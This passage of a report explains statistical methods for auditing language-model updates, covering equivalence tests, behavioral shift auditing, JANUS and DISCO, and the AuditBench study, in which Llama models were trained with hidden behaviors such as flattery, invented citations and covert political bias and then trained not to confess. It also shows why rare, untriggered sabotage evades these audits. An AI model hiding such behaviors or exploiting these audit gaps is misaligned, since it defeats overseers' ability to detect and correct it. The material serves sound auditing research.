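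| Ratio of rates | Twice the original rate | Three times the original rate | Yes |
| Limit derived from harm | 100 more events a day | 2,000 more events a day | Yes |

Suppose a behavior's rate rises from 0.01% to 0.03% in a model that gives 10 million responses a day. The behavior then occurs 3,000 times a day instead of 1,000, but the rise is only 0.02 percentage points. An auditor who used a two-point margin for every behavior would report that nothing important had changed. By the two-rate formula, even an auditor looking for a tripling would need about 78,500 responses per model to detect it with 80% power.

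But ratios can exaggerate a difference. A rise from one in ten billion conversations to three in ten billion is also a tripling, but at the same volume the behavior would go from occurring once every 2.7 years to once every 11 months. That could still matter for a catastrophe, but hardly for a rude reply. A ratio is also undefined if the original model never shows the behavior. If auditors report both models' rates and the expected number of events, readers can judge for themselves whether the difference matters.

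### Limits derived from harm

To derive a limit from harm, auditors divide the number of events that they could accept by the expected use:

highest acceptable rate = acceptable events per day / conversations per day

At ten million conversations a day, a rate of one severe event per 100,000 conversations means 100 events a day. If 100 is too many, auditors have to show that the rate is below 0.001%. To do this with 95% confidence, they need about 300,000 independent conversations in which the behavior never appears. If the developer could accept only one event a day, the limit would be one in ten million, and auditors would need about 30 million such conversations, or three days of the model's traffic.

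Even 300,000 trials is three times what Kaur treats as the practical maximum, so ordinary sampling cannot always verify a harm-based limit. The developer should learn this before the audit begins, and raising the limit to match the budget would only hide the problem.

The limit on a behavior's rate also depends on how much the model is used. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate of one in 100,000 produces one event every ten days. If use grows a hundredfold, the same rate produces ten events a day, so a limit that seemed strict at launch may become far too loose.

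When events have a price, auditors can calculate a break-even point. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (Aisbett, 2024) calculates one for the Covid drug molnupiravir. A course of treatment costs $707 and a hospitalization costs $40,000, so the drug pays for itself only if it reduces the risk of hospitalization by at least 707/40,000, or about 1.8 percentage points. A smaller reduction costs more than it saves, even if it is statistically significant.

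The same reasoning applies to a safeguard for a language model. If monitoring costs one cent per conversation and each event it prevents would have cost $1,000, the break-even reduction is $0.01/$1,000, or one event per 100,000 conversations. At ten million conversations a day, the developer would spend $100,000 a day to prevent 100 events that would have cost $100,000 in total. The $1,000 figure is a judgment, and people who suffer the harm may put it much higher than the developer does.

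### Weighing false alarms against misses

After choosing the smallest effect of interest, auditors must also decide how often the test may be wrong. Researchers habitually use a 5% significance level and 80% power. Lakens (2019) quotes the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who wrote in 1957 that the significance level should depend on the circumstances of each problem.

The costs of the two possible errors offer a way to choose it. Let α be the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and β the chance of missing a difference of the size that matters. P is the probability, before the audit, that such a difference exists. If a false alarm costs C₀ and a miss costs C₁, Aisbett gives the expected loss as:

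expected loss = C₀ × (1 − P) × α + C₁ × P × β

For a fixed sample, reducing α increases β. The best α is the one that makes the total smallest.

Take an audit that tests whether an update has doubled the rate of a harmful behavior from 0.1% to 0.2%. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it has. A false alarm would delay a harmless update at a cost of $1 million, and a miss would cost $20 million. With 23,500 responses per model, the usual test has 80% power. Its 5% level covers errors in both directions, so the chance of wrongly reporting an increase is 2.5%. The expected loss is:

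$1 million × 0.9 × 0.025 + $20 million × 0.1 × 0.20 = $422,500

Misses account for $400,000 of this. If the developer raises α to about 13%, β falls to 4.6% and the expected loss falls to about $211,000. If a miss cost only $200,000, as it might for excessive compliments, the best α would be about 0.3%, and power would be only 52%. Auditors can find these values with the procedure in *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies*, by trying a level of α, calculating β and the average error, and adjusting α until the average stops falling.

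Changing α makes one type of error less likely but the other more likely, whereas collecting more data reduces both. Doubling the sample in the $20 million case would cut the lowest possible expected loss by about $148,000, to about $63,000. The extra 47,000 responses would therefore be worth collecting if they cost less than about $148,000.

Critics object that nobody knows these inputs well, particularly for rare catastrophes. Aisbett's drug example shows how much they matter. For a five-point reduction in risk, the best significance level is 13% if half of such trials involve a worthwhile effect, but 3% if a tenth do. Aisbett also cites Mayo and Morey, who argue that the proportion of true hypotheses is unknowable because a study has no unique reference class. For an unprecedented AI failure, both P and C₁ may be little more than guesses.

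Using 5% significance and 80% power still involves the guess. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) points out that a habitual 5% level implies a judgment about how serious each error is, which researchers never state and which changes with the sample size. In the audit above, with even odds that the rate has doubled, the usual values would be optimal only if a false alarm were about 4.8 times as serious as a miss, which few developers would defend for sabotage. With twice the sample, the same 5% level would imply that the two errors were nearly equally serious.

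A rough estimate of what a miss would cost can work better than the usual values even when it is badly wrong. If the developer assumes a miss would cost $20 million and the true cost is $100 million, the expected loss is about $580,000, compared with $2.0 million under the usual values. But if the true cost is only $4 million, the usual values do better, with an expected loss of about $103,000 compared with $137,000. So the case for using costs is strongest when people at least agree that a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.

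The formula isn't useful for choosing α when a miss would be an extreme catastrophe. If a miss cost $100 billion, the best α for this audit would be about 97%, so the developer would hold back nearly every harmless update. The sample is too small to support such a decision, and the developer needs more data or a different kind of evidence.

Aisbett proposes testing at several significance levels and attaching a different action to each. A developer might collect more data if a difference is significant at 10%, pause the rollout at 1% and withdraw the model at 0.1%. In Aisbett's calculations, when the losses from errors keep the same ratio at every level, the expected loss always falls between those of the best and worst single levels. The developer therefore gives up the lowest possible loss but gets some protection against choosing a bad level.

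Very large samples cause another problem for a fixed 5% significance level. With 50,000 responses per model, a rise from 10% to 12% equals about ten standard errors. An observed gap of two standard errors is significant, but it is far more likely if the true gap is zero than if it is two points. This is known as Lindley's paradox, and *Justify Your Alpha* gives it as one reason to abandon the 5% default. Auditors can also avoid the problem by testing against the smallest effect of interest instead of against zero.

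### Behavioral Shift Auditing

A minimum-effect test checks whether a difference exceeds a chosen threshold. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) builds such a threshold into a sequential test, which lets researchers check the results as the data arrive. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) do something similar for whole distributions of model behavior in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, and call the task behavioral shift auditing.

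The original and updated models answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, then tries to tell the two sets of scores apart. It converts every score to a value between −q and q, where q is less than one-half. The distance between the models is the largest average gap that any network of this kind could produce:

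D = largest average of φ(original model's score) − φ(updated model's score)

The distance, D, is zero if the distributions of scores are the same. Auditors choose a tolerance, ε, and test for evidence that D is greater than ε.

The test keeps a running total of evidence, which Richter and colleagues describe as a bettor's wealth. It starts at 1. For each prompt, if the original's answer scores b and the updated model's answer scores b′, the test multiplies the wealth by:

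[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

The network learns only from earlier prompts, so it can't adapt to the scores it is about to bet on. If the true distance is within the tolerance, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. Auditors can check after every batch and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

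Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero and tested Llama 3 8B against ten versions of it that they had trained to be less safe. Using up to 2,000 samples per test and 48 repetitions, they detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each of three unmodified models with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

To choose a nonzero tolerance, the researchers measured how far a change they considered harmless moved the scores. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings produced a distance of 0.0038. At that tolerance, tests with up to 4,000 samples detected all five versions trained on unrelated tasks in each of 24 repetitions. At a tolerance of 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less, detection rates fell and the tests consistently came back negative. In a translation audit, the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance produced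 by adding examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a specialized multilingual model within 100 samples in nearly every run.

However, a change that seems harmless can set a very loose tolerance. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, adding examples to the prompt produced a distance of 0.0604. With that distance as the tolerance, the test found no significant difference between Llama and another multilingual model after 600 samples, although their average translation scores were 0.079 and 0.123, respectively.

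The tolerance is even harder to justify for rare, severe behaviors. If the score is 1 when the behavior occurs and 0 when it doesn't, D equals 2q times the difference between the rates, so it is always smaller than that difference. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore allows a rise of at least 0.38 percentage points, or 38,000 events a day at ten million daily conversations. Setting the tolerance to zero doesn't solve the problem, because each sighting can at most double the wealth. Reaching 20 therefore takes at least five sightings, and a behavior with a rate of 0.1% would produce only about four in 4,000 responses. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger.

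### Showing that two models are close enough

Because a small audit can miss a large difference, an equivalence test requires evidence before auditors can conclude that two models are alike. Auditors choose a margin, m, and run two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of the first is that the updated model's rate is lower by m or more, and that of the second is that it is higher by m or more. If auditors reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than m in either direction. They can reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

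Suppose two models each show a behavior in 10 of 1,000 responses, or 1%, and the margin is half a percentage point. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval runs from −0.73 to +0.73 points, so auditors can't rule out a difference larger than the margin.

For 80% power, the sample size is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 6,800 responses per model

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each one-sided test. The second value is 1.282 instead of the usual 0.84 because chance can make either test fail, so each may fail only 10% of the time. With 6,800 responses, the models pass if their observed rates are less than about 0.22 percentage points apart, a difference of about 15 sightings.

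This calculation assumes that the true rates are equal. If they were 1% and 1.25%, the difference would still be within the margin, but auditors would need about 22,000 responses from each model to show it. If they only need to show that the updated model isn't worse by half a percentage point, a single one-sided test is enough. If the true rates are equal, that test takes about 4,900 responses from each model.

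A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough for the models to count as equivalent. In the earlier example of compliments at 10.0% and 10.5%, the 90% interval ran from about 0.2 to 0.8 points. It excludes zero but lies entirely within a one-point margin, so an auditor could correctly report that the models differ and that the difference is too small to matter.

The half-point margin is too wide for rare behaviors, since rates of 0.01% and 0.03% would easily pass as equivalent. Margins based on harm require many more responses. If two models each had a rate of one in 100,000, auditors would need about 1.7 million responses from each to show that the rates differ by less than one in 100,000.

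### An audit of equivalence claims

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, then report that it performs as well as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited such claims in method papers, official model descriptions and vendor documentation. Singh fixed the rules before calculating any verdicts. A source qualified if its text or a table caption claimed that a compressed model's benchmark results were equivalent to the original's, or negligibly different. Singh later excluded one of the 17 candidates because the quotation recorded for it didn't appear in the source.

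None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave numbers that they had measured after the fact. Singh therefore applied a margin of two percentage points to all of them and calculated how many test questions each comparison needed:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Because both models answer the same questions, only these disagreements add noise to the difference between their scores. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the typical d was 14%, so the formula gives 2,164 questions for a two-point margin and 8,656 for one point.

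None of the sources reported d, so Singh estimated it from similar public comparisons. Five claims lacked the information needed for the calculation or used an unsuitable measure. Of the other 11 claims, only one was based on too few questions. The paper on the compression method GPTQ used 1,838 but needed 2,010. Even that result is uncertain, because 1,838 would be enough if the models disagreed on 11.8% of questions instead of the assumed 13.0%.

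The audit therefore shows that most equivalence claims were made without defining "equivalent". It doesn't show that most of them rest on samples that are too small. Singh's own count of undersized evaluations depended heavily on the margin chosen. The published count was four for ten days, because Singh had used each source's largest reported difference as its margin. It fell to one when Singh returned to the uniform two-point margin.

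The requirements are also somewhat too low. Singh's formula uses 0.84 where the equivalence calculation above uses 1.282, which gives about 60% power instead of the stated 80% when the true difference is zero. Correcting this would increase every requirement by about 39%. GPTQ would then need roughly 2,780 questions, and other claims could fall short of their requirements.

Models with equal average scores can also differ on individual questions. Singh examined 1,707 public comparisons between compressed and original models and found 145 in which both had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of these, the two models answered different questions correctly. Similarly, an update could stop a model from deceiving users about one subject and make it deceive them equally often about another. An equivalence test on the overall rate of deception would miss this change, so auditors also need to compare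 the models' answers prompt by prompt.

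## Tests in which the right answer is known

When an audit of a real model finds nothing, the result alone doesn't show whether the behavior is absent or the audit missed it. Researchers therefore also run audits whose right answer they know in advance. They can plant a behavior in a model, or simulate data that contain a real difference, and measure the audit's power as the share of tests in which it finds the behavior or difference. Unlike power calculated from a sample-size formula, this measurement reflects every way the audit can fail, including when the auditing model writes unhelpful prompts or overlooks evidence. To measure false alarms, researchers can scramble the data so that no real pattern remains and count how often the audit still reports one.

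Such a test measures power only against the kind of effect the researchers planted. An audit may reliably find a behavior that appears in half of a model's answers and still have almost no chance of finding one that appears in 1 out of 1,000.

### Checking error patterns against decoys

Auditors who look for patterns in a model's errors by comparing failure rates across enough groups of prompts will find some large gaps by chance alone. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure for checking such patterns before anyone reports them.

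In the researchers' main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer 160 questions, each by finding a renewal code in a document full of linked tables. They deliberately made some questions harder. In the easy version, one table gives the project's code directly. In the hard version, the model has to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model answered 102 questions correctly. It failed 65% of the hard questions and 7.5% of the easy ones, a gap of 57.5 percentage points.

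JANUS starts from a list of yes/no properties, such as whether the chain is long or whether the needed rows come late in their tables. Auditors must fix the rule for choosing and defining these properties before they look at the errors. This test used ten, five of which were combinations of the other five. The researchers split the questions into a discovery half and a holdout half. In the discovery half, they calculated the gap in error rates between questions with and without each property.

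To see how large a gap chance can produce, they took a property's yes/no labels and shuffled them among the questions. The result is a decoy, which has as many yes labels as the real property but no connection to the errors. The researchers made 200 of them. For any threshold, JANUS then estimates what share of the properties above it are false:

estimated false share = (L / K) × (decoys that pass) / (real properties that pass)

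L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most 10%. With 10 real properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass only if at most 12 decoys also pass, because (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10.

Properties that pass are then tested on the holdout half. The gap there must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points, and both groups must contain enough questions. In the controlled audit, six properties passed both stages. Five of them involve the long chain, so they are versions of one finding, which the researchers had planted. The sixth was a surprise, because the model made fewer errors when the needed rows came late. Repantis and colleagues treat it as specific to this experiment. When they split the same answers in 200 other ways, the long chain passed every time, but the sixth property passed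 in only 144 splits.

They also applied JANUS to two public benchmarks whose true patterns are unknown. They used 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require a model to combine several facts, and the 115 questions from LongBench v2 that met their limits on length and answer format. Of the seven properties tested on MuSiQue and the 41 tested on LongBench v2, none passed even the discovery stage. SliceLine, an existing tool that searches for groups with high error rates, did find candidates, including a LongBench v2 group with a 93% error rate.

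A separate run on LongBench v2 shows why such candidates need checking. Decoys have no connection to the errors, yet one in 20 had a gap of more than 32 points. One real property had a gap of 36 points, and a test of this property alone gave a p-value of 0.008, but the gap shrank to 5 points on the holdout questions.

### How often JANUS is wrong

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues kept the properties fixed and shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times. To measure power, they simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from 40% to a higher value and the others had no effect.

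| | Controlled audit | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Patterns confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of confirming any false pattern when none is real | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Power for a true gap of 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Power for a true gap of 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Power for a true gap of 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
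| True gap needed for about 80% power | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

The long-chain gap of 57.5 points was well above what an audit of this size needs for detection. The same audit would miss a 15-point gap more than nine times out of ten. The two benchmarks could therefore have real patterns of that size even though the audits found none, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge. In an audit like the one on LongBench v2, JANUS would confirm a real 15-point pattern less than half as often as it would confirm at least one false pattern when there were no real ones. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different simulations.

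The number of decoys explains much of the high false-report rate on LongBench v2. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a lone property passes the discovery stage only if its gap is larger than every decoy's. If no property matters, and the gaps are independent and never tie, the largest gap will belong to a real property about 29% of the time (41/141). In the simulation, at least one property passed this stage in 23% of runs. Raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut the chance of a confirmed false pattern from 8.4% to 3.7%.

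Standard methods did at least as well as decoys, and Repantis and colleagues don't claim that decoys are better. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. Its chance of confirming a false pattern was 1.4% to 1.6% in all three settings.

### What a ten-point gate excludes

The holdout check requires a gap of at least ten percentage points. If a behavior's rate is below 10% in both groups, the true gap must be less than ten points, so JANUS cannot reliably report it, no matter how much data is available.

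Suppose a model plants faults in 5% of its answers about one programming language and never in answers about others. With 40 holdout answers about that language, the observed rate has about a 14% chance of reaching the 10% needed to pass the check. With 1,000 such answers, it almost never reaches 10%, because more data brings the estimate closer to the true rate of 5%.

For gaps above ten points, Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout examples that pass the check 80% of the time:

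n ≈ 0.84² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)] / (gap − 0.10)²

Here p₁ and p₀ are the error rates with and without the property, and π is the share of examples that have it. If π is one-half and p₀ is 40%, a gap of 15 points requires about 275 holdout examples, and a gap of 11 points requires about 6,900. The discovery stage requires separate examples.

A ten-percentage-point threshold is a reasonable smallest effect of interest when a model gets 40% of its answers wrong. Auditors looking for sabotage would have to set the threshold far lower before they start, and would then need the large samples that comparisons of rare behaviors require.

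### Multiplying evidence over several batches

JANUS tests a fixed list of properties on a fixed set of answers, but an auditing agent usually proposes a claim, collects some answers, and decides whether to continue with that claim or try another. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a method called DISCO for this situation.

Some hypotheses in DISCO compare two groups of prompts, such as the hypothesis that an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than an aggressive one. Others compare a rate with a threshold. In one task, an image model had to complete half-drawn symmetrical patterns, and the agent proposed that the model succeeds less than 90% of the time when the pattern is a column of stacked characters. The agent has to choose the statistical test before it sees any responses. A separate model call then writes a batch of prompts, the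 target responds, a judge scores the responses, and the test produces a p-value.

If the first batch looks promising, the agent will want another. Ordinary p-values don't allow for this, because an auditor who keeps testing until the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed even if the behavior doesn't exist. DISCO therefore converts each p-value into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Auditors choose κ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. With κ = 0.5, the formula is simply 0.5/√p:

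| p-value from one batch | e-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 |

If there is no real effect, for example because the rate is exactly at the threshold, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the e-value averages 1. An auditor can therefore multiply the e-values from successive batches, and the product behaves like the bettor's wealth in behavioral shift auditing. Two batches with p-values of 0.001 each give 15.8 × 15.8, or about 250.

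After the last batch, DISCO applies a rule called eBH, the counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. It ranks the hypotheses by their e-values and finds the largest number k for which the k-th e-value satisfies:

e ≥ K / (k × α)

The procedure reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values if each of those e-values is at least K/(kα), where K is the number of hypotheses and α is the target false discovery rate. With ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, a lone finding needs an e-value of 10/(1 × 0.1) = 100. If two hypotheses stand out, each needs 50, and if five do, each needs 20. The two batches above have a combined e-value of 250, which is enough for a lone finding, but one batch alone would not be.

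Converting p-values to e-values loses considerable power when there is only one batch. A single batch needs a p-value of 0.000025 to reach an e-value of 100, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would accept a lone finding among ten hypotheses at 0.01. But eBH's guarantee holds however strongly the hypotheses depend on one another, which matters when one agent proposes many related claims. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the lost power with a "boosted" version that multiplies the e-values by a correction factor.

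### Counting only the hypotheses that the agent tests

The eBH rule normally requires auditors to fix K, the number of hypotheses, in advance. With a budget of 900 queries and batches of 30, an agent could test up to 30 hypotheses, so the safe choice is K = 30. A lone finding then needs an e-value of 300. But if the agent spends three batches on each hypothesis, it tests only ten. A lone finding with an e-value of 250 would then be rejected under K = 30, even though it would pass under K = 10.

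Auditors can't simply use the actual count, though, because it may depend on the results. If chance results favor a false hypothesis, an agent may keep testing it instead of proposing others, which lowers K when the e-value is misleadingly high. The usual proof of the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

Madras and colleagues solve the problem with two restrictions. First, DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling (50 in their experiments) or after a maximum number of batches (three). Second, the model that chooses the next hypothesis never sees the target's answers, only a coarse label for each earlier hypothesis, such as weak or moderate evidence. Given these labels, the exact e-value of a false hypothesis is independent of how many others the agent tests, so the proof works with the actual number of hypotheses tested.

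A false hypothesis still has a small chance of reaching the ceiling by luck, in which case the guarantee doesn't hold. The researchers' bound on this chance averaged 2.3% in their image experiments and 4.1% in their text experiments.

Hiding the answers doesn't seem to have hurt the search. In the text experiments, the restricted version averaged 8.9 true discoveries per run. A version that showed the agent the exact e-values and the target's failures averaged 5.3, because it needed a more cautious guarantee.

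### What fewer false discoveries cost

Madras and colleagues first tested DISCO on simulated data with known answers. The agent searched a space for regions where the success rate was above a 25% baseline. DISCO kept the false discovery rate below each target from 1% to 20% and found more of these regions than a version of eBH with K fixed in advance. A simpler rule declared a discovery whenever a single e-value passed 1/α. It did not adjust for the number of hypotheses, and its false discovery rate exceeded the targets. Every method missed most of the regions because the researchers had deliberately made the search hard.

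The experiments with real models covered five tasks, including finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which it draws orange cats unusually often. The results below are averages per run. Methods that control the false discovery rate had a target of 10%.

| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images |
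|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no statistical test | 4.0 | 3.5 | 27% | 53% |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2% | 10% |
| Batch-by-batch testing, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 1% |
| Batch-by-batch testing, no correction for K | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% | 1% |

Of the five methods without a test, the investigator agent was the most reliable, but its false discovery rate still averaged 40% across both kinds of task. The worst approach was asking the target about its own habits. One image model predicted that its accuracy would fall below 90% on dense patterns or dark backgrounds, but it then succeeded 99 times out of 100.

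With eBH added, the five methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average, partly because only half of each budget was left for exploration. DISCO tests as it explores, and it made about 60 to 70% more true discoveries than the version with K fixed in advance. It also beat every method that used no test, although the researchers capped how many patterns those methods could report.

The last row shows that, in these tasks, batch-by-batch testing without correction for the number of hypotheses was nearly as reliable as DISCO and found about as much. But it failed in the simulation, where real behaviors were sparse and most hypotheses were false. An audit for something as unusual as sabotage is probably closer to the simulation.

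These experiments also had no answer key, so the researchers retested each discovery with 100 new queries and counted it as true if the p-value was 0.05 or less. This works well for large effects. The hypothesis about stacked characters passed easily on one model, which succeeded 70 times out of 100 against the threshold of 90%. But suppose an agent correctly reports that a behavior occurs more than 20% of the time, and its true rate is 25%. To pass, the behavior must appear at least 28 times in 100 queries, which happens only about 28% of the time, so the count of true discoveries would usually leave this one out.

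The researchers estimated the false discovery rates in the table with the Storey estimator, which uses the whole distribution of p-values instead of a single cut-off and is less prone to this error. Neither method would detect a mistake that the judge makes in both rounds. The agent that proposed the hypotheses also ran the verification.

### How rare a behavior DISCO could find

The batches in these experiments contained 20 to 50 queries, and DISCO gave each hypothesis at most three batches, or 60 to 150 queries. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, a behavior would have to occur in at least 4.9% of responses with 60 queries, or 2.0% with 150. A behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses would appear in 6% to 14% of such tests.

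DISCO also stopped testing any hypothesis early if its e-value fell below 0.99, which would usually happen if the behavior did not appear in the first batch. A behavior with a rate of 1% has an 82% chance of not appearing in a first batch of 20, and a 61% chance of not appearing in a first batch of 50.

A sighting also has to count for enough. Take the hypothesis that a model sabotages its user's work in more than 0.1% of responses, with batches of 50 and κ = 0.5:

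| Sightings in a batch of 50 | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 0.00002 | 115 |

If this hypothesis is the only finding among ten, it needs an e-value of 100. One sighting in each of three batches gives only about 12. If the true rate is 1%, ten times the threshold, the hypothesis has about a 4% chance of reaching 100 before DISCO drops it. That chance rises to 80% at a true rate of about 4.5%. The boosted version would do somewhat better, but not well enough to detect a rate of 0.1%.

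These limits come from the settings, which suit the frequent habits Madras and colleagues were looking for. The mathematics allows larger batches, but an auditor would need 2,995 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of responses. Testing ten such hypotheses would take about 30,000 responses, 33 times the largest budget in the experiments. Auditors would also have to drop the rule that abandons a hypothesis after one batch without the behavior, because most small batches will not contain a rare behavior even when the hypothesis is true.

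### Models with planted behaviors

An agent that investigates a model freely can fail before any statistical test begins if it never proposes the right hypothesis. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These behaviors include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

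The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many models admitted the behavior when asked. In their announcement of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The method that explicitly penalized confessions reduced that rate to about 2%. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

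The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and talk to the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens of its own, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a judge model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

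| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User messages with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With the second tool, the target writes the user's message instead of its own. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. These methods helped only when another model generated 20 or 100 different inputs at a time. Without that help, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The last tool altered the target's internal activity, which often made the target admit to faults it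 didn't have and led the agent to pursue false leads.

Conversation alone and the three basic tools differ by at most one percentage point. Even if all 896 audits per tool were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about 2.3 points, so these results give no reason to prefer one over another. The gains of 16 to 22 points from generated inputs are much larger than this standard error. However, all the audits concern the same 14 behaviors, so their average is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on other behaviors.

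How a model learned its behavior mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time in the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training. Text completion with generated inputs succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models, probably because it resembles their training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

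### Frequent behaviors and hidden triggers

Success also depended on how readily the behavior appears. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in nearly every response of the models trained to show them, and the agent found these reliably through conversation alone. Other behaviors need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else. Plain conversation often failed to bring out this kind of behavior.

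The right tool could greatly raise the success rate. When the agent had this model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried that claim in conversation and identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. For a model trained on documents to be skeptical of AI regulation, Sheshadri and colleagues report that plain conversation succeeded in 1 of 16 audits, a tool that lists interpretable features of the model's internal activity in 8, and text completion with generated inputs in 15. Sixteen audits are enough to show differences this large but too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% interval for 8 successes out of 16 is about 25% to 75%.

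Agents sometimes saw a behavior and still failed to recognize it. One model becomes steadily more excited as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for ordinary flattery. The chance that an agent sees a behavior is therefore only an upper limit on the audit's power, unless the agent can identify the behavior in some other way.

### What the hit rates mean for rare behaviors

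The behaviors planted in AuditBench's models are frequent under the right conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each model with 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, and every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama. They didn't measure how often the behaviors would appear in ordinary use, where some might be very rare. If one user in 10,000 mentions working at Anthropic, the favoritism this triggers affects about 0.01% of conversations, though an auditor who thinks of the trigger can see it almost at once.

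If a model instead sabotages one task in 1,000 with no identifiable trigger, the auditor can't find a prompt that makes the sabotage frequent and can only collect more answers. Ten ordinary messages give a 1% chance of seeing it. One call to a tool that generates 100 inputs raises the chance to about 10%, and ten such calls raise it to 63%. The auditor would then have to notice one bad answer among 1,000 good ones. AuditBench's tools also cut each answer off after 128 tokens, which is too short to show most sabotage of a long coding task.

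So a success rate of 58% on AuditBench doesn't mean that the same agent would find 58% of rare behaviors. For one that occurs at random in 0.1% of responses, the rate would probably be far lower. The planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to find because the models can reproduce the documents that taught them the behavior, which is why some tools worked. A model that picked up a habit as a side effect of ordinary training would have no such documents to reproduce, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that behaviors which emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit.

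AuditBench also measures only how often agents miss a planted behavior. An agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong, and the benchmark includes no models without a planted behavior on which false alarms could be counted. The investigator agent in the experiments of Madras and colleagues follows the same approach, and about 40% of its discoveries were false when no statistical test was used. An agent can therefore score high on AuditBench while making many false claims, although some of the guesses counted as wrong may describe real quirks of the original Llama.

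None of these studies planted a behavior at a rate as low as 0.1%. Researchers could do so without any new training by sending one in 1,000 of an auditor's conversations, chosen at random, to a model with a planted behavior and the rest to the original model. They would then know the true rate, and they could separate the audits in which the behavior never appeared from those in which it appeared but the auditor failed to recognize it.

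## Measuring very small probabilities directly

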